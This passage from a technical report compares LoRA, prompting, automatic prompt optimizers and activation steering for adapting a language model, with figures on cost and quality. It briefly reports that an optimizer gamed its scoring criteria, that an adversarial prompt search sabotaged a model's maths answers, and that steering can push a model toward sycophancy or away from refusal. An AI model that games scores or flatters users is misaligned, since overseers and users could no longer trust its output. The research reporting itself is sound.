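Actual runs need more memory than the figures in the table. The 31 GB that FinLoRA measured for LoRA barely changed when the batch doubled or the rank halved, so most of the excess over 17 GB probably comes from how the software stores the weights. The 4-bit version needed 8.3 GB, at rank 8 with four texts per batch. The company could therefore do the 4-bit run on a 24 GB consumer card, with most of its memory free for longer texts.

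### Two-thirds of the arithmetic

The saving in computation is smaller, and Schulman and colleagues show why by counting the operations for one matrix and one token. Let $W$ be an $N \times N$ matrix. The table counts multiplications, each of which comes with an addition.

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: multiply the input by $W$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Backward: gradient for the input | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
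| Backward: gradient for $W$ itself | $N^2$ | none |
| All three steps for $A$ and $B$ | none | $6Nr$ |
| Total | $3N^2$ | $2N^2 + 6Nr$ |

$A$ and $B$ have $Nr$ weights each, and each of those weights takes part in all three steps, which gives $6Nr$. The ratio of the totals is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$ and rank 16, this ratio is 67.4%. At rank 256 it rises to 79%. A frozen matrix still requires two-thirds of the computation of a trained one, because both the forward and backward passes go through it. Freezing saves a larger share of memory, cutting each weight from 16 bytes to 2.

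For the company, LoRA would cut a 20-minute run to about 13.5 minutes, saving about 22 cents. In practice it might save less. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-3's training speed with LoRA from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, which cut the time per token by about a quarter. In one of Fireworks AI's comparisons, full fine-tuning used only 8.6% more GPU time than a rank-128 adapter. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no difference in seconds per step between the two methods on eight H200 GPUs. Their GPUs ran at less than about 15% of peak speed, so arithmetic was not limiting the speed of training.

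LoRA reduces the computation in a whole training step because leaving out the gradient for $W$ saves far more than the adapter adds. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, describes it as a misconception that LoRA reduces computation, since the adapter adds operations, which is correct for the forward pass. The survey also notes that LoRA speeds up training across several machines because they have far less data to exchange.

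### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with less compute is only useful if the model learns the task equally well. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied when it does. They tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of written-out reasoning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and judged the models by their loss, which is a more precise measure than the quality of sampled answers.

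For small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves, but the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher. A fit across 14 models put the ratio at 9.8, though for very short runs the best ratio seemed to be about 15. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Using the same learning rate for both methods will make LoRA look worse than it is, which matters when reading older comparisons.

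The choice of layers also matters. Hu and colleagues attached LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many researchers copied them. Schulman and colleagues got much better results when they included the larger matrices that process each token separately. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference, because an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did worse than one with 0.24 billion in the larger matrices.

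LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in two situations. With large batches, its loss was worse, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid this problem. The more basic limit is the adapter's capacity. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly once the data exceeded what they could store.

Schulman and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate this limit. Earlier experiments by other researchers indicate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of new information per token. The company's 5 million tokens hold at most about 5 million bits, while a rank-16 adapter with 44 million weights could store about 88 million. The estimate assumes that the model memorises everything, so learning a style should take less capacity.

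Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) tests one task, writing up clinical notes with Qwen3-4B. Ranks of 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 did worse at 30,000. The notes follow a template, and Baseten expects more varied work, such as mathematical proofs, to need higher ranks even with less data.

Reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity. Schulman and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, and even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. They had expected this because the model learns from one reward per answer, which carries roughly one bit of information regardless of the answer's length. In one run, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which gave it about 320,000 bits to learn from, while a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights. They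 predict that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million answers.

The two kinds of training also performed equally in larger runs with Qwen3-8B, and both taught the model to backtrack and check its own work. Hugging Face repeated the comparison on its own 3-billion-parameter model, in a guide with the same title, and found matching reward curves over 500 steps. LoRA therefore removes the memory problem from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't reduce the time the model spends writing answers.

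### Where full fine-tuning still has an edge

Earlier results had been less favourable to LoRA. Alderete and colleagues summarise *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning, both from instruction data and in continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text). Rank 256 closed the gap only for the instruction data. This agrees with the capacity limit, since continued pretraining uses far more data. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning were far from low-rank. Capturing 90% of their variation would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

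The two methods can also change the weights in different ways even when they reach similar scores. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input, adds one pattern to the output and has a certain strength. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adds strong new components, which they call intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning does not. When they weakened these components after training, the model got better at predicting general text and hardly any worse at its task, which means that much of the components' effect was unwanted. They also found that intruder dimensions build up when a developer uses LoRA to train a model on one task after another, and that such models tend to do worse. The company could avoid this by training a new adapter from the original model whenever its requirements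 change.

LoRA can change a model less overall than full fine-tuning does, even if it introduces intruder dimensions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA also left the first and last matrices, which convert tokens to activations and back, unchanged.

O'Neill and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of 2026, with a set-up close to the company's. They trained nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the differences were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap shrank as models grew. When graders scored the models' answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. The training data came from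 a process designed to satisfy those same graders, so the scores measure how well the models learned the task as specified, not how good the specification was.

Their best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, while Schulman and colleagues found a factor of ten. Short runs may account for part of the difference, since 5,000 examples make only a few hundred updates. The exact value matters little, because the loss hardly changes over a wide range around the best rate. Still, the company should not start from the rate that works for full fine-tuning.

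Alderete and colleagues show how much the choice of learning rate can affect a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on their safety task. The difference disappeared when they searched for each method's learning rate in the same way, but they did this for only one of their two model designs. Adding a one-sentence reason after each verdict in the training examples also raised LoRA's accuracy by 4 points, while adding an empty sentence of the same length had no such effect.

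Fireworks AI found something similar with Qwen3.5-9B. On Nexa VM programs, full fine-tuning was at first 31 points ahead of LoRA. With better learning rates, LoRA got 475 of 480 programs exactly right and full fine-tuning got 474. On a puzzle about arranging the parts of a chip, LoRA caught up after Fireworks AI supplied more varied examples and raised the learning rate. A bigger adapter clearly helped only on register allocation, the task of assigning a program's values to slots in a processor. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 increased the share of valid answers by 8 points and closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning.

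Full fine-tuning had a clear lead over LoRA in only one test, in which Fireworks AI trained a single model on all three tasks and gave each task about a third of its usual training. LoRA was 11.25 points behind on average at rank 32, and a better learning rate and rank 128 reduced the gap to 4.29 points. That figure comes from a single run, and Fireworks AI had not yet searched for the best learning rate for full fine-tuning on this mixture of tasks, so the true gap might be larger or smaller. When each task had its usual amount of training, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

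Across these tests, a poor learning rate often reduced accuracy more than using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning is most worth trying when the dataset is very large, or when one model has to learn several hard tasks from limited training, and neither condition applies to the company's task.

### What LoRA runs have cost

In FinLoRA, a benchmark of LoRA methods on financial tasks, a whole LoRA training run on four A5000 GPUs took 14.9 hours and cost $15.50, at $0.26 per GPU-hour. QLoRA took 14.1 hours and cost $14.66. Its 4-bit model used about a quarter of the memory but saved only 5% of the time. FinLoRA puts the price of commercial fine-tuning at $162 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and $312 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It also compares its $15 with the $2.7 million cost of BloombergGPT, but that sum paid for pretraining a model from scratch rather than fine-tuning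 one.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) report some of the lowest costs for reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about mathematics, using rank-32 adapters on two L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. Their best model cost $9, including $8 for about four hours of training on both GPUs. A full pass over the data cost $14, and all the experiments together cost $798.

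The best model's average score on six tests was 50.6, compared with 41.2 for the base model, but part of that gain is luck. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest score. The copies saved just before and just after it scored 43.6 and 43.1. Two of the six tests have just 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the score on either test by more than 3 points.

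They also ran a steadier evaluation, which averaged ten runs on the three smallest tests and added a seventh test. The base model scored 45.8 and one of the Tina models scored 48.3. DeepScaleR, another team's model that had full training on the same problems, scored 48.4. LoRA did as well as full training, but both improved the model by less than 3 points.

Wang and colleagues estimate that DeepScaleR cost $3,629 to train, 260 times as much as their $14 Tina run. LoRA can only account for a small part of that difference, because it saves at most a third of the arithmetic. The Tina run also used 7,000 problems, compared with about 40,000 for DeepScaleR, and limited answers to about 3,600 tokens. A fairer comparison is with another team's full training on the same 7,000 problems, which cost $42, three times as much as the Tina run.

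These prices exclude labour, which took up most of the company's project. LoRA doesn't make writing examples any faster, but O'Neill and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the rest of the work. One is to skip most of the search for a learning rate. With LoRA, a rate of 0.001 came very close to the best result for every model tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the company would have little need to try eight rates.

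The other way is to have a model write the examples. For each customer task, a model drafts an answer, an automatic grader identifies what is wrong with it, and the model revises the answer until it passes. Nobody has to write the 5,000 answers, but the customer's experts spend weeks helping to build the grader. This method suits tasks with clear criteria, such as finding critical errors in a document. For a quality like good tone, a company might find it quicker to correct answers from its own records.

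### One server, many adapters

A merged LoRA model runs as fast as the original, but merging ties a copy of the model to one task. A provider with many customers can keep the adapters separate instead. The server holds one frozen base model and all the adapters in memory, and uses the adapter specified in each request.

At each weight matrix, the server multiplies the activations of all the waiting requests by $W$ in one operation. It then computes $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ for each request, where $x$ is that request's activations and $A$ and $B$ come from its own adapter, and adds the result. For a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter step increases the arithmetic by about 0.5%. Sharing the multiplication by $W$ saves time because the server can read the base model's weights from memory once for, say, 32 requests from 32 customers. According to Schulman and colleagues,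 the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both support this.

Adapters take up far less storage than fully tuned copies of a model. A rank-16 adapter for the company's model takes up 88 MB at 2 bytes per weight. A hundred of them need 8.8 GB, so they fit on one H100 beside the 16 GB base model and leave more than 50 GB for conversations. A hundred fully tuned copies would take up 1.6 TB, enough to fill twenty H100s with weights alone. For GPT-3, with smaller adapters on only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred tuned models would need 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for full copies.

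Fireworks AI lets adapters share a deployment, but each fully tuned model needs its own. A small improvement in quality from full fine-tuning therefore has to justify the extra GPUs as well as the extra training. The case for adapters is strongest for a provider with many customers who each send occasional requests. A company with one tuned model and enough traffic to keep a GPU busy would gain little from sharing, and could merge its adapter into the base model.

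## The case for prompting instead of training

Even a small adapter needs a set of examples and a training run, but the customer-service company could avoid both by prompting. Its staff would write a paragraph of instructions, perhaps add a few sample answers, and have their software put that text before every customer's message.

### How a model learns from its input

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write a model's answer $y$ as a random draw:

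$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$$

Here $x$ is the customer's message, $\phi$ is the text the developer adds to it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the possible answers. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, whereas prompting changes only $\phi$.

The added text changes the model's output through the attention steps. If $\phi$ contains three short, formal answers, "Your" becomes a more likely first word and "Hi" a less likely one, much as happens after fine-tuning. The weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only while the text is in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Models acquire the ability in pretraining, where the next word often depends on a pattern from earlier in the document.

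*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) credits the use of prompting instead of training to Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that could do many different tasks from prompts, often without fine-tuning. GPT-3 depended heavily on well-chosen examples. Later models had instruction training of the kind Ouyang and colleagues developed. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), these models may not need examples, so a description of the task can be enough.

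Prompting needs no backward pass or optimizer state, so any machine that can run the model can also adapt it. It produces no tuned copy or adapter to store, and one server can give each customer a different behaviour by changing only the text in each request. Prompting also works with models whose weights the developer can't download.

The biggest practical advantage of prompting is probably that changes are faster. If the answers keep ending with the shop's opening hours, the staff can add a sentence to the prompt to stop this, and the next customer gets the new behaviour. Nobody has to correct the examples and train the model again. Testing still takes as long as before, and the extra text adds to the price of every request.

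### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

For several years, OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models without access to the weights. It is now closing this service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that will happen on January 14, 2027, only eight days after the deadline for new jobs.

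OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. Two years earlier, in a post promoting the service, it had predicted that the vast majority of organisations would develop customised models.

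The closure is better evidence about demand for fine-tuning than about how well it works. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini families as tunable. Customers therefore had to choose between tuning an older model and prompting a newer one, and many may have chosen the newer model for reasons unrelated to prompting. A tuned GPT-5.5 might still beat a prompted one. OpenAI's own costs may have mattered too, because a fine-tuning service takes up GPUs and staff. One user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that GPUs were scarce, but OpenAI has not given this as a reason.

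Not all other providers have followed. In May 2026, Sawers reported that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through the cloud services Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, respectively. Developers can also still fine-tune open models. Sawers, who writes for Tessl, a seller of tools for the software around models, also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, another company in that business. Voss says a few firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while most others are improving their prompts, tools and tests.

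### Letting a model improve the prompt

Writing a prompt by hand takes a lot of trial and error, which software can automate. The best-known comparison with training comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a prompt optimizer of the same name. The optimizer starts from a simple prompt, a set of tasks and a way to score the answers.

In each round of GEPA, the model tries a few training tasks with one of the prompts found so far. A language model then reads the prompt, the complete attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool of prompts. When GEPA has used up its budget of trial runs, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

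GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task. It discards any prompt that another matches or beats on every task, and favours those that lead on many tasks. This helps because a search that always revises the prompt with the highest average can get stuck on one idea. With Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, GEPA's approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the current best.

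The main argument for GEPA is that text carries more information than a numerical reward. If a reviewer writes that an answer is too long and repeats the customer's question, a language model can immediately turn that comment into a rule. Reinforcement learning would reduce the same judgement to one number and need many more attempts to identify the problem.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this against GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 trial runs for each task.

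| Task | No adaptation | GRPO | GEPA | Trial runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several articles | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
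| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than LoRA fine-tuning on five of the six tasks, with between a third and a thirteenth as many trial runs. The "up to 35x fewer rollouts" that Agrawal and colleagues advertise counts only the runs before GEPA found its best prompt (678 on IFBench). They got a similar result with full fine-tuning, so the choice of LoRA doesn't explain the gap.

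The number of trial runs GRPO gets matters more. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, one step of reinforcement learning takes 256 runs, so 24,000 runs would be about 94 steps. They trained Qwen3-8B for 1,100 steps, or about 282,000 runs, on CodeIO, which asks for the output of computer programs. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 22.8% to 41.4%, while a GEPA prompt on the untrained model reached 30.2%. On a harder version of HoVer, the untrained model scored 2.6%, GEPA 10.1% and reinforcement learning 19.7%.

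Agrawal is also a lead author on this second paper, which concludes that prompts alone typically can't match the gains from changing weights. Together, the two papers suggest that GEPA works better with a few thousand trials and reinforcement learning works better with hundreds of thousands. Alternating between the two methods gave the best results, 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on the harder HoVer.

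### Later tests of prompt optimizers

In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues published *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, which tests GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. It brought no improvement on HotpotQA, where the search for Qwen ended with the one-line prompt it had started from.

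The HotpotQA result doesn't directly contradict Agrawal and colleagues, because Giummarra and colleagues set an easier task. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for the relevant articles, and GEPA improved its search queries. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, and both models already scored over 81 with the one-line prompt. A longer prompt written by hand lowered their scores by more than 2 points. Part of the gain on MATH-500 had little to do with mathematics. DeepSeek's new prompt instructed it to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a fixed form, which turned near-misses into exact matches for the scoring software.

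Some apparent gains are luck. A search that tries many prompts on a small validation set will usually find one that happens to do well there. If no prompt is really better than the original, Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the best of $k$ prompts will still appear better by about

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation tasks and $\sigma_\Delta$ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from task to task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with 9 prompts, 100 tasks and a $\sigma_\Delta$ of 18.1 points, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points on the validation tasks, and it did slightly worse than the original on new ones. The company should therefore keep some test messages out of any search and use them only at the end.

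A prompt can also raise the score without improving the answers. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, found that the optimizer TextGrad gamed the scoring criteria at a rate of 86%, compared with 37% for their own method. They also found that some existing methods made prompts 14.7 times as long as the original.

How much a prompt optimizer helps depends on the model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tried six optimizers on eight models. Most models solved more chess puzzles with at least one of them, but the best optimizer varied from model to model, and some pairings of optimizer and model made the results worse. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that searching for better prompts produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on the strongest reasoning models. These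 models may already do most of what a longer prompt would tell them to do.

Evidence is mixed on whether a prompt that works well on one model will work well on another. The prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, not far below the 65.2 it reached with prompts generated for it. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that the advantage of an optimized prompt often disappears on another benchmark or model. When the company replaces its model, it can start with the old prompt but should test it again.

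### Sensitivity to wording and order

An old objection to prompting is that results can depend on trivial details. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises 2024 experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. The order of examples can also matter, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites research in which the best order for one model often didn't suit another.

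Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this instability comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 phrasings. The usual scoring software looks for an answer in one exact form, or compares the probabilities of the listed options, and can mark a correct answer wrong because the model worded it differently. With this scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the phrasings. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

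People who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judging model. They also found that for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 phrasings changed whether the answer was right. Wording can therefore affect individual answers even if it hardly changes the average.

Larger models are also less sensitive to how instructions are worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had Qwen3 models judge search results using instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning. Sensitivity fell sharply between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning reduced it by a further 54% to 71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 8 billion, the size of the company's model.

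For a deployed service, sensitivity to wording is mostly a problem when someone edits the prompt. The company would use the same instructions for every customer, so it could choose a wording that works and keep it. But an edit can sharply reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 mini fail at AIME-2025 problems. Adding a few irrelevant facts, including some about honey and the Nile, cut its score from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Nobody would write such a prompt by accident, but even additions that look harmless should be tested.

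### The size of the context window

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. OpenAI's guide therefore lists the ability to use more examples than fit in a single request as an advantage of fine-tuning. Giummarra and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash with a 250,000-token window, which fits at most 250 of the company's 5,000 examples.

This limit matters less for a task that a few rules can describe. The company needs only one sentence to ask for brief, formal answers. An optimizer can also condense what it learns from many examples into instructions. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an older optimizer that puts whole examples in the prompt. Where examples are necessary, using many of them can make the results more stable. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites a 2024 study in which long-context models became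 much less sensitive to the order of examples when they received hundreds of them.

### What instructions fail to teach

Prompting works best when the model already has the ability and needs instructions for using it. *Compile as Hypothesis* concludes that a better prompt can fix how a model approaches a task but can't make up for knowledge it lacks. If the missing knowledge is a fact, such as the status of an order, software can add it to the input. A skill that takes practice is harder to supply through a prompt. On AIME-2025, reinforcement learning with GRPO improved Qwen3-8B by 10.7 points, even though the run was short, while the prompt optimizer GEPA improved it by 4.7.

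Tiwari and colleagues saw a larger difference on another set of mathematics problems, where they alternated between changing the prompts and changing the weights. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from changing the weights. They suspect that the starting model was poor at following instructions, in which case better prompts could not have helped it much.

Some behaviours may also be hard to change by prompting, at least in small models. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses models' tendency to approve of users' actions more often than people would. As an alternative to training, GEPA searched for a prompt that would bring Qwen3-8B's verdicts into line with people's. After about 8,000 trial runs, it had found nothing better than the original prompt. A person might still have written a prompt that worked, and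 a larger model might have responded better.

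## The case for activation steering

Activation steering needs no training and no extra text in the input. While the model runs, the software adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to each token's activations at one layer, and the later layers use the altered values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, one for each activation a layer outputs for each token. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 8 KB, compared with 88 MB for a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

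### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, made steering vectors from a single pair of short prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the word "Love" and then on the word "Hate", recorded the activations entering one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With a multiple of the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test, they made a vector from the word "weddings" and an empty prompt. When they added it at layer 6 of 48, more than 90% of the model's continuations of a neutral opening mentioned weddings or marriage, compared with about 2% without it.

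Earlier researchers had run a separate gradient descent search for each steering vector. Turner and colleagues needed only forward passes, so any machine that could run the model could also make the vector. In a 2024 revision of their paper, they called fine-tuning "significantly more costly" and said they had found most of their example pairs within minutes. They also described fine-tuning as better understood and more flexible, and doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill.

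A vector from a single pair worked for some behaviours and not for others, and its effect depended on the prompt. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged each vector over hundreds of pairs. (Many papers cite the conference version, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) They steered the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In one example, a user proposed eating only dessert. With the sycophancy vector added, the 7-billion-weight model's reply called this a great idea. With the vector subtracted, the reply did not recommend the diet, and it warned about sugar and fat.

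Panickssery and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two L40 GPUs, while making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one. The vector therefore took less than a quarter of the GPU time.

### Making and applying a vector

To steer its model, the customer-service company would need pairs of texts that differ in little besides the wanted quality. Its staff could take 200 customer messages and write two answers to each, one brief and formal, the other long and friendly. If they leave out the order details, a message and one answer together might average 200 tokens.

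The software runs all 400 texts through the model and records the activations at a layer. Every token has its own 4,096 activations, so the developer has to reduce these to one list per text, for example by using only the last token's activations or by averaging over the answer. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions followed by the letter of an answer, and recorded the activations at that letter. The two texts in each pair differed only in that one token.

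The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{-})$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^{+}$ is a text with the wanted quality, $x_i^{-}$ is its counterpart without it, and $a$ gives the recorded activations. When the model answers a customer, the software changes the activations $h$ at the same layer:

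$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose one of the 4,096 activations averages 0.8 in the formal texts and 0.3 in the friendly ones. The vector's entry for that activation is 0.5, so at a strength of 2 the software raises the activation by 1.0. An activation with the same average in both groups doesn't change. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues added theirs only at the start of the prompt, and the attention steps carried its influence to later tokens.

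Pairing the texts cancels most of what is unrelated to style, such as the late parcel that both answers in a pair deal with. Any other consistent difference between the paired answers remains, so the vector would capture an unwanted habit in the formal answers just as training would. The vector would also combine brevity and formality in a fixed mixture, so the company would need a separate set of pairs for each to adjust them independently.

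LoRA also adds something to a model's activations, but what it adds depends on the input. A plain steering vector is the same for every token of every message, so it suits a general tendency, such as a formal tone, better than a rule that applies only to some messages.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a forward pass goes through all of them, so one run over the texts yields 32 candidate vectors. Nobody can tell in advance which will work best. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on 50 new questions per behaviour, once adding the vector and once subtracting it. The effect was clearest at layer 13 and its neighbours in their 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in their 13-billion-parameter one.

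Their recordings help explain why the middle layers worked best. In the smaller model, the activations for refusing and complying were still mixed together at layer 9 but clearly separated at layer 10, so a vector from an earlier layer would have captured little of the difference. The effect also dropped steeply when they added the layer-13 vector at around layer 17 or later. They suggest the model may already have used the relevant information by then.

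The steering strength must be high enough to change the output visibly but not so high that it spoils the text. The useful range depends on how the developer made and scaled the vector. Turner and colleagues typically used values between 3 and 15, while the dessert answers came from strengths of 2 and −2. Developers have to tune the strength again for each kind of vector, unlike the learning rate for LoRA.

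A quick way to choose a layer and strength is to compare the layers at one strength, then compare strengths at the best layer. With 32 layers and 14 strengths, this means testing 46 settings instead of 448. This method can miss the best combination, because activations generally grow from layer to layer, and a strength that suits one layer may be too weak for another. Panickssery and colleagues searched in two steps and acknowledged this limit.

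### Concepts as directions

The 4,096 activations for a token are a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a steering vector is a direction in that space. Steering works only if a concept such as formality corresponds to roughly the same direction in different contexts. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, moving the activations in the formality direction should make a text more formal whether it concerns a parcel or a refund. If the direction for parcels were opposite to the one for refunds, the differences would cancel in the average and the vector would have almost no effect.

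Activation steering has a precedent in older word vectors, which were lists of numbers that stood for words. Researchers could complete some analogies by adding and subtracting them. Panickssery and colleagues compared their steering vectors for Llama 2 with the model's activations for individual tokens in ordinary answers. The activations for "I cannot help" pointed partly in the direction of the refusal vector, while those for a phrase about hacking into a friend's account pointed partly in the opposite direction.

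A match of this kind could be a coincidence that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Steering is stronger evidence, as Turner and colleagues argue, because it changes what the model writes. The later layers must therefore use information along that direction, at least in the contexts tested.

Steering vectors can also keep working after further training. Panickssery and colleagues made vectors from the original Llama 2 model, which had only been pretrained, and found that they also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. A company that updates its model might therefore be able to keep its old vector, but it would have to test this.

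Ostermann and colleagues defend only a weak form of the hypothesis. They accept that it may fail for some concepts, layers or models, but argue that approximate directions are common and stable enough to be useful. They also warn that a model's representations of different concepts overlap, so steering the model towards formality might also change something the company didn't intend to change.

### Trained vectors and feature dictionaries

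A developer can also find a vector by training. Training changes only the vector, leaves the model's weights frozen, and computes the loss on example answers, as in fine-tuning. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, trains a small low-rank edit instead, so that the change depends on the activations it receives. ReFT resembles LoRA but edits activations at chosen layers and tokens instead of adding to the weight matrices. A rank-1 version, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it.

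According to Ostermann and colleagues, ReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer weights than LoRA. The computation falls by much less, because the backward pass must still run from the output down to the edited layer. For an edit halfway through the model, the forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per weight per token and the backward pass through the upper half takes about 1 more. The total is half that of full fine-tuning on the same text. Recording activations for a difference vector takes a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, because it needs only the forward pass.

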